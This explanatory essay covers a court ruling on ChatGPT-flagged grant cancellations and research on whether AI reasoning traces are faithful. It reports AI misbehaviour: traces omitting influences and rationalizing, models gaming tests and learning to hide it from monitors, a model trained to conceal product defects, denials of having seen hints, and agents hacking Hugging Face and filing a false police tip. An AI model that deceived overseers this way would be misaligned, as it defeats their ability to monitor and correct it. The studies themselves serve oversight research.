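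NEH employees had rated grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wanted to find more grants to cancel. Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of projects and asked whether each one related "at all" to DEI. He required answers of under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and followed by an explanation. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

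Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". ChatGPT linked a whaling museum's exhibition to DEI because the exhibition would create an "inclusive" experience. It linked the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany to DEI because the repair would celebrate historic architecture and culture. DOGE marked 1,057 grants as DEI. McMahon found no example of Fox disagreeing with ChatGPT's rationale and sparing the grant.

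These reasons existed before the cancellations, so they were not after-the-fact reasons in *Chenery*'s sense. But the prompt made ChatGPT answer before explaining, like the Chinese judges in Liu's experiment who ruled before writing their reasons. A language model writes in order, so the printed explanation could not have influenced the "Yes" before it. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have guessed that Fox wanted grounds for cancellation and supplied them. That is possible but untested, and ChatGPT sometimes answered "No".

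Two of ChatGPT's answers come close to a counterfactual test. It marked a discussion series about Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a programme of war literature for veterans and others in West Texas. The projects differed in other ways too, but McMahon concluded that the veterans' ethnicity explained the different answers.

It is less clear how much the rationales affected the cancellations. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the aim was a "clean slate" after the Biden administration. Only about 40 grants from that period survived, and DOGE cancelled more than 300 without marking them as DEI. Many of the 1,057 grants might therefore have lost their funding whatever ChatGPT answered. McMahon found that the government had unlawfully targeted both DEI and grants associated with Biden.

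Fox sent the recipients a standard letter in McDonald's name. It cited the agency's priorities, the president's agenda and a failure to comply with the grant's terms, though nobody had checked whether individual recipients had complied. The letter did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He had asked DOGE to spare projects with no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

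When the recipients sued, the government produced an administrative record of 27 documents, none of which revealed the use of AI. McMahon ruled the record incomplete and ordered another search, which turned up about 3,700 more documents. The government's lawyers defended the cancellations as a way to reward merit and cut waste, but she found no evidence that merit had played any meaningful role. They also argued that any discrimination in the classifications came from ChatGPT. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", so the government was responsible for the reasons it adopted.

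McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the Constitution and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She did not decide the claim that they were arbitrary under ordinary administrative law, because recent Supreme Court orders had left unclear whether her court could hear that claim. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that she permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations.

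She could reconstruct the process largely because Fox had saved ChatGPT's answers in his spreadsheets. Officials had also used Signal, a messaging app, which had automatically deleted some of their messages. McMahon declined to penalize the government for the deletions because the recipients had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to hide evidence from them.

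## Do AI reasoning traces show what produced the answer?

In the humanities grants case, ChatGPT answered before it explained, but reasoning models first write a trace, often hundreds or thousands of words long. The trace could therefore affect the answer. Since 2023, researchers have been testing how often it does, and how often it leaves out something that influenced the answer.

### Working memory or commentary

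A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes all the text so far, including its own output, through a fixed number of layers of calculation. Within one pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. An early layer can use a later layer's result only if the model writes that result as text, which becomes part of the input to the next pass.

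Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory. A person multiplying two large numbers on paper relies on the page similarly. With an easy question, the model's layers may compute the answer before the model writes anything, in which case the trace plays no part in producing it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

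Information in the prompt can reach the answer through the trace or directly, because the model can still read the prompt when it answers. Suppose a lender asks a model whether debts of $1,890 a month exceed 40% of a monthly income of $4,500. The model writes in its trace that the debts are 42% of income, then answers "yes". Changing "42%" to "38%" in the trace should change the answer to "no" if the model relied on the trace, but the answer should stay "yes" if the model worked it out directly from the prompt.

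Both routes can operate in the same loan decision. The applicant's debts might affect the answer through the trace while their address affects it directly. Training does not rule this out. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), developers mostly reward reasoning models for correct final answers, which encourages traces that help produce those answers, even if the steps in the traces don't validly lead to them.

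### Planting a hint

The most common test of traces is counterfactual. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a sentence attributing that answer to a professor. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the trace mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the trace has probably left out something that changed the answer.

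*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the answer in that position on new questions, but never mentioned position in their explanations. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

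Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had such training, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 (reported in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space is a poor explanation for the omissions.

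Young extended the experiment to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 exam questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, 41,832 runs in all. One hint only reordered the options. The other five added text to the prompt and changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint. A second method searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

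| Source of the suggested answer | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

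With Claude as the judge, the models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do noticeably better.

The gap between the two columns is largest for the professor hint. The keyword search counted any trace with a phrase like "the professor said", whereas Claude judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. Some traces probably mentioned the professor's opinion and then gave a seemingly independent argument for the same answer. A reader of such a trace would know about the professor but would still be misled about what produced the answer.

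DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly double its result in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. These rates therefore depend heavily on the test, and developers have since replaced most of the models involved. Young also ran each question only once per condition, so some answers may have changed by chance.

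The models mentioned the hint much less often in their final replies than in their traces. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the models were prompted to select one answer, so they may have just replied briefly. Either way, a user who saw only the reply would usually not learn about the hint.

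Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can report everything a large network does. They sampled up to 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several traces would mention the hint. When the hint was attributed to a professor, the chance across 16 traces was close to 90% for the small model Gemma 3 4B.

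That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because 16 attempts would produce at least one mention of the professor about 89% of the time even if each trace had only a 13% chance of including one. Zaman and Srivastava reply that extra attempts made little difference for less conspicuous hints, which suggests that the kind of hint matters as well as luck. But a user normally sees one trace, and if it omits a hint that changed the answer, it is unfaithful whatever the other 15 contain.

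### Contradictions without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful traces in answers to ordinary questions (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which "yes" to one meant "no" to the other, and had 15 leading models answer each question ten times.

In one pair of questions, the first was whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second was the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, often reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. It incorrectly answered "no" to the second in 126 of 200 attempts. In the published example, its reasoning was that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Either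 argument might convince someone who saw only one answer, but the model applied a different standard to each question. Courts similarly compare the jurors a lawyer strikes with those the lawyer keeps.

A pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

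Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks almost perfectly faithful on this test and quite unfaithful on Anthropic's, probably mainly because the two percentages cover different cases. Anthropic's includes only cases where a hint had changed the answer, while this test's includes every pair of questions, including the many where the model had no strong lean. Comparing paired answers also can't detect an influence that affects both questions consistently.

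Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the results may instead arise because rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. In that case, the trace might accurately reflect inconsistent knowledge. As evidence against this explanation, they found that the model's internal state partly encoded the lean before the trace began. When they sampled more answers from the models with the lowest rates, about three-quarters of the flagged pairs still qualified, so some of the original cases were noise.

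### Cutting and editing the trace

Hints test whether a trace leaves something out. Researchers alter the trace to test whether the answer depends on what the trace does contain. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut off an Anthropic model's traces after each sentence and had the model answer from what remained. The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

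This is roughly what the working-memory account predicts. Without a trace, the model correctly answered 96% of the easiest science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems. An exception was a test of logical reasoning, where the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one point, so a model's answers can evidently depend on a trace that barely improves them.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced traces with rows of dots. The dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Barez and colleagues cite later research in which dots did help models, particularly those trained to use them. When Lanham and colleagues reworded the traces, accuracy changed little, which is evidence against information being hidden in the phrasing.

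On most tasks, larger models depended less on their traces. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) pointed out that this finding came from a single family of models. But the finding makes sense if more questions are easy for a more capable model.

Jia and Mu (2026) tested the effect of difficulty more directly in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, put a mistake into one step of the trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The mistake led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The pattern was similar when they used only numerical mistakes, which led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic.

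A task's difficulty depends on the model, so a trace that affects the answer in today's model may affect it less in a better one. Jia and Mu also see a problem for anyone monitoring traces. On easy tasks the trace may not affect the answer, while on hard tasks the model may act on a faulty step before anyone can intervene.

The test is hard to interpret when the final answer is still correct despite the mistake. The model may have ignored the mistake, in which case the trace was probably commentary, or it may have corrected it, which would mean it was using the trace carefully. Jia and Mu had another model sort these cases, and the share it classed as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on how they worded its instructions.

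In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Basu and Chakraborty deleted one sentence at a time from the traces of 16 models, instead of adding errors, and checked whether the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. For GPT-5.4, it changed only 0.1% of the time when the task was to decide whether a film review was positive.

Deleting sentences one at a time can miss how much a model depends on its reasoning trace. Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model, solved 96% of school mathematics problems with a trace and 2% without one, so the trace was clearly essential. Yet deleting any single sentence changed only 1.4% of its answers. One likely reason is that traces repeat themselves, so a number in a deleted sentence still appears in the next one. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the individual steps were interchangeable. That may be true, but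 the test cannot distinguish interchangeable steps from repeated ones.

They also wrote artificial reviews to see when sentences matter more. When a review contained a single clue, deleting a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time. When it contained conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, the figure was 35%. Contested loans and court cases usually have arguments on both sides, so a model's trace may have more influence on those decisions than on simple ones, though this is an extrapolation from film reviews.

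The two editing methods seem to give conflicting results for models trained to reason. Jia and Mu found that a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 was generally less likely to be misled by a mistake. Basu and Chakraborty found that deleting a sentence changed the mathematics answers of two larger R1 models more than 90% of the time. The results may be compatible, because Jia and Mu let the model keep writing, so it could check and correct its work.

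### Measuring the flow of information

Each of these tests needs a suitable hint, question or edit. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, wanted a measure that would work on any task. They ask how much of the information that determines the answer passes through the trace. If *P* is the prompt, *C* the trace and *A* the answer, a faithful trace should satisfy two conditions:

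$$H(A\mid C)\ \text{is low}\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(P;A\mid C)\approx 0$$

*H*(*A* | *C*) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after someone reads the trace. If it is low, the trace is *sufficient*. *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is how much of that remaining uncertainty the prompt would remove. If it is close to zero, the trace is *complete*. A third condition is that the trace is *necessary*, meaning that altering it changes the answer.

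Suppose a model's trace notes that an applicant's debts are 42% of income and that the bank often waives its 40% guideline. The model then refuses the loan because of the applicant's address. The trace is incomplete because it leaves the answer open, and someone could predict the answer better by also looking at the address in the prompt.

But suppose the address instead prompts the model to write an argument against a waiver, ending with "refuse". The trace now determines the answer. The second quantity can never exceed the first, so if the trace leaves no uncertainty about the answer, it automatically counts as complete, even though it never mentions the address. The measure can therefore miss an unmentioned influence on what the trace contains, although it can detect information that bypasses the trace.

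Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that a hint can influence a model's answer partly through a trace that does not mention it. They took such traces, which a model had written after seeing a professor's hint, and paired them with the original question without the hint. The model became more likely to choose the suggested answer. Some of this effect could come from the model copying a conclusion stated in the trace, but even then the trace contributed to the answer. Such a trace resembles the opinion of a judge who looked for a legal argument because of an unstated sympathy for one party.

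Jia and colleagues estimate these quantities by preventing the model from reading either the prompt or the trace while it answers, or by measuring how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each. They tested the measures on Qwen3-8B, whose traces acknowledged influential hints 89.4% of the time, and on a model derived from DeepSeek-R1, whose traces did so 54.3% of the time. As expected, the sensitivity measures rated Qwen as more faithful. But blocking the trace affected Qwen's answers less than the other model's, which would suggest that Qwen was less faithful. Jia and colleagues consider this a fault in the blocking measure, but Qwen may have depended less on its traces even though they mentioned hints more often.

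*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason to distinguish these properties. It found that models tended to give the same answer with and without a trace when they already leaned strongly towards it, and that unfaithful traces were more common when they leaned only weakly. Similarly, a loan officer might see at once that an applicant's debts are far too high, refuse the loan, and then record the debts as the reason. That reason is faithful even though it was written after the decision.

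### Judging a single trace

Most of these results are averages over many questions, but a person who receives one decision wants to know whether the trace for that decision is faithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), Shen, Wang and colleagues had two experts label more than 1,000 traces from four models, then compared eleven ways of detecting the unfaithful ones. Even among the 790 traces that led to correct answers, the experts considered 185 unfaithful.

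The most successful methods had another language model read the trace. On a scale where 100 means catching every unfaithful trace with no false alarms, the best of these scored between 42 and 79, depending on the model and subject. A method that adds mistakes to the trace scored between 15 and 67. In a later audit of the same benchmark, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a model acting as judge was again the only behavioural method to beat the comparison baseline.

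This is weak evidence of success in detecting unfaithfulness, because the experts could not observe how the models had reached their answers. They looked instead for signs in the text, such as skipped steps, contradictions and one-sided arguments. A model that looks for the same signs in the same text will naturally match their judgments more often than an experiment will. The benchmark may therefore reward methods for recognizing implausible traces rather than unfaithful ones. A fluent trace that omitted a decisive influence could fool both the experts and the model judging it.

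### The case against treating traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace should not count as an explanation until someone has verified it. They don't expect it to describe every calculation, but they think the answer should depend on its steps and the text should include every critical cause. A trace that mentions a hint meets only part of this standard, because it may omit other influences.

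Lindsey and colleagues gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The trace looked like an ordinary derivation, but when the researchers followed the model's internal calculations, they found that it had worked backwards from 4, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. The trace was a rationalization in a fairly strict sense, and a reader who checked only whether each step followed from the last might have missed it.

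Barez and colleagues also think the problem is partly built into the technology. A network performs many calculations in parallel and may reach the same result by several routes, while a trace describes one sequence of steps. More capable models may produce traces that are more convincing but no more faithful. Yet when Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces, about 22% relied on the traces to reveal how a model worked, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

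Barez and colleagues give three reasons for demanding more of a model than of a person: people's accounts can be compared with documents, training can teach a model to hide its aims, and researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. The first is less persuasive for everyday decisions, since a refused borrower seldom sees the lender's notes. The other two are stronger, but inspection is still difficult. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none of them helped another AI predict how changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour.

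### The case for using traces in oversight

Korbak and colleagues agree that traces are incomplete, but they want to use them to detect misconduct. A monitor that reads traces can catch a model cheating or planning sabotage without a full account of the model's reasoning, as long as some sign of the misconduct appears in the text. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, so a monitor can catch behaviour that is hard to spot from actions alone.

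Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why such signs may appear. A model may tend to think out loud even when it does not need to, although this habit could disappear. The task may also be so hard that the model has to use the trace as working memory. They suspect that many of the most dangerous acts, such as a long attempt to evade detection, are this hard. They caution that a necessary trace may still be unreadable or contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and that future models may be able to do more without writing anything down.

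The argument gives less reason to rely on the trace when looking for discrimination than when looking for an elaborate plot. A model may need the trace as working memory to carry out a long cyberattack, but not to mark down an applicant because of an address. It could write a careful, useful analysis of the applicant's debts while the address influenced the result directly.

Traces are also better evidence of misconduct than of innocence. If a model writes that it will refuse an applicant because of an address, an investigator has a strong lead but should still test whether the address mattered. If the trace mentions only debts, the investigator learns little about whether the address mattered. The prosecutors' notes in *Foster* had the same limitation.

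The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues support using traces for monitoring, and Korbak and colleagues warn against treating a harmless-looking trace as proof of safety. They differ mainly in emphasis and in how reassuring they find it that hard tasks require written reasoning. On the evidence so far, a trace offers useful leads about what produced an answer but is not by itself a faithful explanation.

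### The same test on judges and models

The hint experiment has the same form as Spamann and Klöhn's experiment on federal judges, with the hint in place of the defendant's character. But each judge decided the war crimes appeal only once, so the researchers could compare only groups of judges.

A model can answer the same question thousands of times with no memory of earlier attempts. Karvonen and colleagues used this to investigate mistakes that arose without any planted hint. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two values in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused it. An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2, so an examiner could afford to run many of them on a model that makes decisions about people.

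Even repeated tests can miss a cause that the tester doesn't suspect. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent propose and test 5 to 15 changes for each behaviour, and they warn that its explanations could still miss important causes. They also cite a method for making traces more faithful that improved results by 35 points on planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. Good results on planted hints may therefore be weak evidence that traces will reveal influences nobody thought to plant.

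The models in Young's study acknowledged the irrelevant influence far more often than the judges did, but that does not make them more honest. Many of the hints were conspicuous, and a professor's opinion is a respectable reason to reconsider an answer, while dislike of a defendant is an embarrassing reason to uphold a conviction. The judges were also writing for others to read, so their opinions are more like a model's final reply than its trace, and nobody has a record of what they thought before they started writing. Asking a model directly may not reveal what influenced its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing any hint even when one had influenced their answers, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied that position had affected their choices.

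## Training on and legally requiring AI reasoning traces

A model's reasoning trace can become less faithful if the developer penalizes what the model writes in it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described an accidental case in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The model could earn good scores by *gaming* its tasks, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google penalized gaming, but the system that applied the penalty could also see the model's reasoning.

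Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results in which signs of gaming in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training, while words about gaming became 61% less common. The share of its gaming that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the amount of gaming, there were 126 instances at the end for every 100 at the start. The model left about 11 of the original 100 unmentioned, compared with 46 of the 126, so silent gaming roughly quadrupled. The number of instances it mentioned at all fell only slightly, from about 89 to 80. The amount of talk about gaming fell much further, perhaps because the model had become briefer on the subject.

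In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of gaming stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though the size of the effect could be quite different in a large production model. OpenAI had found the same pattern in a deliberate 2025 experiment. Baker and colleagues penalized a model when a monitor detected signs of cheating in its trace, and the model learned to keep cheating while writing about it less openly.

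Similarly, if a bank disciplined its loan officers for writing "bad area" in the margin of a file, it would probably see fewer such notes and lose its best way of finding out who was refusing people because of their address.

### Pressure without a direct penalty

Some developers therefore avoid rewarding or penalizing the content of traces. OpenAI has compared the trace to a person's private thoughts, which are not punished as "thought crimes".

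According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, training that rewards only a model's final answers can still disguise its reasoning traces. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may also start writing safe-looking reasoning. And because the answer comes after the trace, a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the trace. Two changes to the training procedure reduced these effects without making the model worse at its tasks.

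Training on documents about monitoring can alone change a model's traces, too. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels trained GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. They also trained it on documents describing a monitor that read its traces and warning that the company would shut it down if the traces revealed any concealment. The researchers included no examples of disguised reasoning and did not penalize the traces, but the model kept denying defects and became less open about it in its traces.

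Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reproduced this experiment in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. When a product had a defect, their model denied it 55.6% of the time, and a monitor reading the traces caught only 39.5% of those denials.

A law on reasoning traces would generate thousands of public documents, which developers might use as training data. If those documents described penalties for what a trace contains, future models could conceivably learn to disguise their reasoning. The effect would probably be much weaker than in the experiment, where researchers wrote the documents for the purpose and trained the model on them directly.

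Developers also train models to be brief because long traces are expensive to produce. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B this way and had another model rate its traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. The average for difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The loss was modest, but it happened without the developer intending to hide anything, and a reader would not know what was missing.

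### Training for faithful or informative traces

Training can also improve traces. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for traces that help a reader predict what the model would have done in different circumstances.

The method builds on the hint experiments, in which a model answers the same question with and without a hint. A second model reads the hinted question, the trace and the answer, then predicts the answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its trace to state the hint's influence, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely.

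On a set of logic problems, a monitor reading the model's original traces recognized 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. With traces produced after training, it recognized 87% and raised false alarms less than 3% of the time. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model that always cited the hint as the reason for its answer would be no more faithful than one that never did.

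The training did not make the models ignore hints. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and added that she thought it was not. The model agreed with her both before and after training, but its trace became more honest. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it was adjusting its response to align with her perspective.

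Instructing a model to be faithful was much less effective than training it to be. Hase and Potts tried several instructions on Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model. On a 100-point scale that rewards catching influential hints and avoiding false alarms, the best instruction scored 25 points below training. A law that only required companies to tell their models to explain themselves fully would therefore probably achieve little.

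The method helped far less when the second model had to predict answers to related questions instead of the effect of a hint, and training on one task did not help with the other. It also worked poorly when the hint counted *against* an answer, raising the score from 53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer. This could matter for refused applicants, who mostly want to know what counted against them, although a comment marking an option as incorrect is very different from an address on a loan application.

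Anwar and colleagues used neither hints nor a monitor. Their model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt, and each trace earns a reward for how much it reveals about its own output:

$$r=\frac{1}{L}\,\log\frac{p}{q}$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives an output after that output's own trace, *q* is the average probability it gives the same output across all the traces, and *L* is the output's length in tokens. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own trace than it is on average across the traces.

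Suppose a model writes two traces about a loan, and refuses the loan after the first. If the probability of "refuse" is 90% after the first trace and 30% after the second, the average is 60%, and the reward is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. If both traces are vague and leave the probability at 60%, the reward is zero. The method concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalizes the model for changing which output follows a given trace, so that the model cannot easily develop a private code.

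Anwar and colleagues tried this on models that had already learned to misbehave from other training. One was the customer service model that denied defects. Another wrote programs that passed the visible tests without solving the problem, and had learned to hide this from a monitor.

| Model | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after | Caught by monitor before | Caught by monitor after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
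| Programming | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer service | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Much of the improvement came from better behaviour rather than more open admissions of cheating. The programming model solved 48.6% of its problems properly, up from 11.2%, and the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained. For the model trained to be brief, the method recovered 56% of the lost quality on science questions, but only 24% on competition mathematics. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they damaged these models in controlled ways, so the method may not work as well on stronger agents that go wrong on their own.

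A more basic problem for anyone who wants real reasons is that a trace counts as informative here if it predicts the output, and a good rationalization does that very well. Like the information-flow measures, this reward can miss cases where something the trace doesn't mention, such as an address, influenced what the trace argues. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper on the same reward, warns that in the extreme case the trace could repeat the output. Hase and Potts's method could penalize a trace for omitting the address, but only if somebody thought to vary the address.

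### The outlook for traces

These methods will be of little use if models no longer need to write down their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the models' poor control over their traces as reassuring, presumably because a model that cannot control what it writes is less able to hide its intentions.

Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) was less optimistic. Monitorability is how well a reader of a trace can tell what a model is doing or will do. OpenAI studied two rough indicators of it: how well models reason without a trace, and how well they control what they write in one. Models that predict ordinary text better before any specialized training can do more without a trace, and some design changes have the same effect. Training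 by reward and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their traces. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

There are signs that this has begun. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's new model did less of its reasoning in visible text. In December, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, announced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its tests of unreleased models suggested several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its traces better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist.

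Traces are worth reading for now. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 study of leading models, found that monitors did better when they could read traces than when they could see only a model's actions. But a law that relied on traces alone could become outdated within a few model generations.

### What the law requires now

No rule in force in the European Union, or in the US states with laws on the most advanced models, appears to explicitly require developers to produce, keep or show reasoning traces.

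The European rules closest to a trace requirement are the logging duties in the AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Developers and the organizations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The articles do not mention reasoning, so a company could argue that it complies by logging inputs, outputs, times and errors and discarding the trace. These duties are also among the high-risk rules that the Digital Omnibus proposed to delay. An organization could also satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 without quoting a trace.

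Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the act, and can use a voluntary code of practice to comply with them. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the code lists "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" among the safety measures a developer might take, along with filtering training data and releasing a model in stages. Developers who sign the code must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, which Constantin interprets as requiring them to report on monitorability. The report includes samples of the model's output in safety tests, so the AI Office may see some traces, but the code gives nothing to a person whom a model has turned down.

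California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 also requires developers who redact their published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years, but it sets no such period for reasoning traces. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticizes state laws for requiring companies to report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. The reporting duty is also narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but SB 53 did not apply, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Congress has not passed an equivalent federal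 law, although members have proposed several.

Older and more general rules might cover some traces. Under Regulation B's record-keeping rule, a trace arguably counts as information the lender used to evaluate the application if the lender's model relied on it to reach an answer, but not if it was only commentary. A lender deciding what to delete would then have to determine whether the model relied on the trace, which researchers find difficult. American courts also expect a company to preserve relevant records once it has reason to anticipate a lawsuit, but the traces may be gone by then.

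*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder for us to scrutinize. It cites a series of incidents in 2026, including the Hugging Face attack and a false tip that an Anthropic agent submitted to a police department.

The argument is strong for incidents like these. An investigator who knows only that an agent entered another company's computers cannot easily tell whether it misunderstood its task or planned the intrusion, and the remedy depends on which it was. The argument is weaker for ordinary decisions about people. An accountable lender needs a decision process that somebody can test, and a points-based scorecard meets that standard without any written reasoning.

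A law could require a company to have its model write a trace, to keep the trace, to show it to the person affected, or to answer for its content. These duties would influence what the model writes in very different ways.

### Requiring a model to write its reasoning

A duty to write would make a model reason in text before it answers. This would at least rule out the method in the humanities grants case, where ChatGPT explained its answers only after giving them. Reasons written before a decision can affect it. For example, the Chinese judges who wrote their reasons before ruling were less swayed by sympathy. The duty would also discourage developers from adopting designs that do most of their reasoning outside the text.

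However, a law can make a model write a reasoning trace without making its answer depend on that trace. If a model can decide an easy loan application without a trace, a required trace will mostly be commentary on a decision already made, which is how rationalizations arise. The requirement would probably work best on hard cases, where models tend to write useful reasoning anyway.

A stricter law could ban models that reason well without text. That would preserve more of the trace's value, but it would make models considerably less capable. The ban would also be hard to define, since every language model does some reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues make the milder recommendation that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

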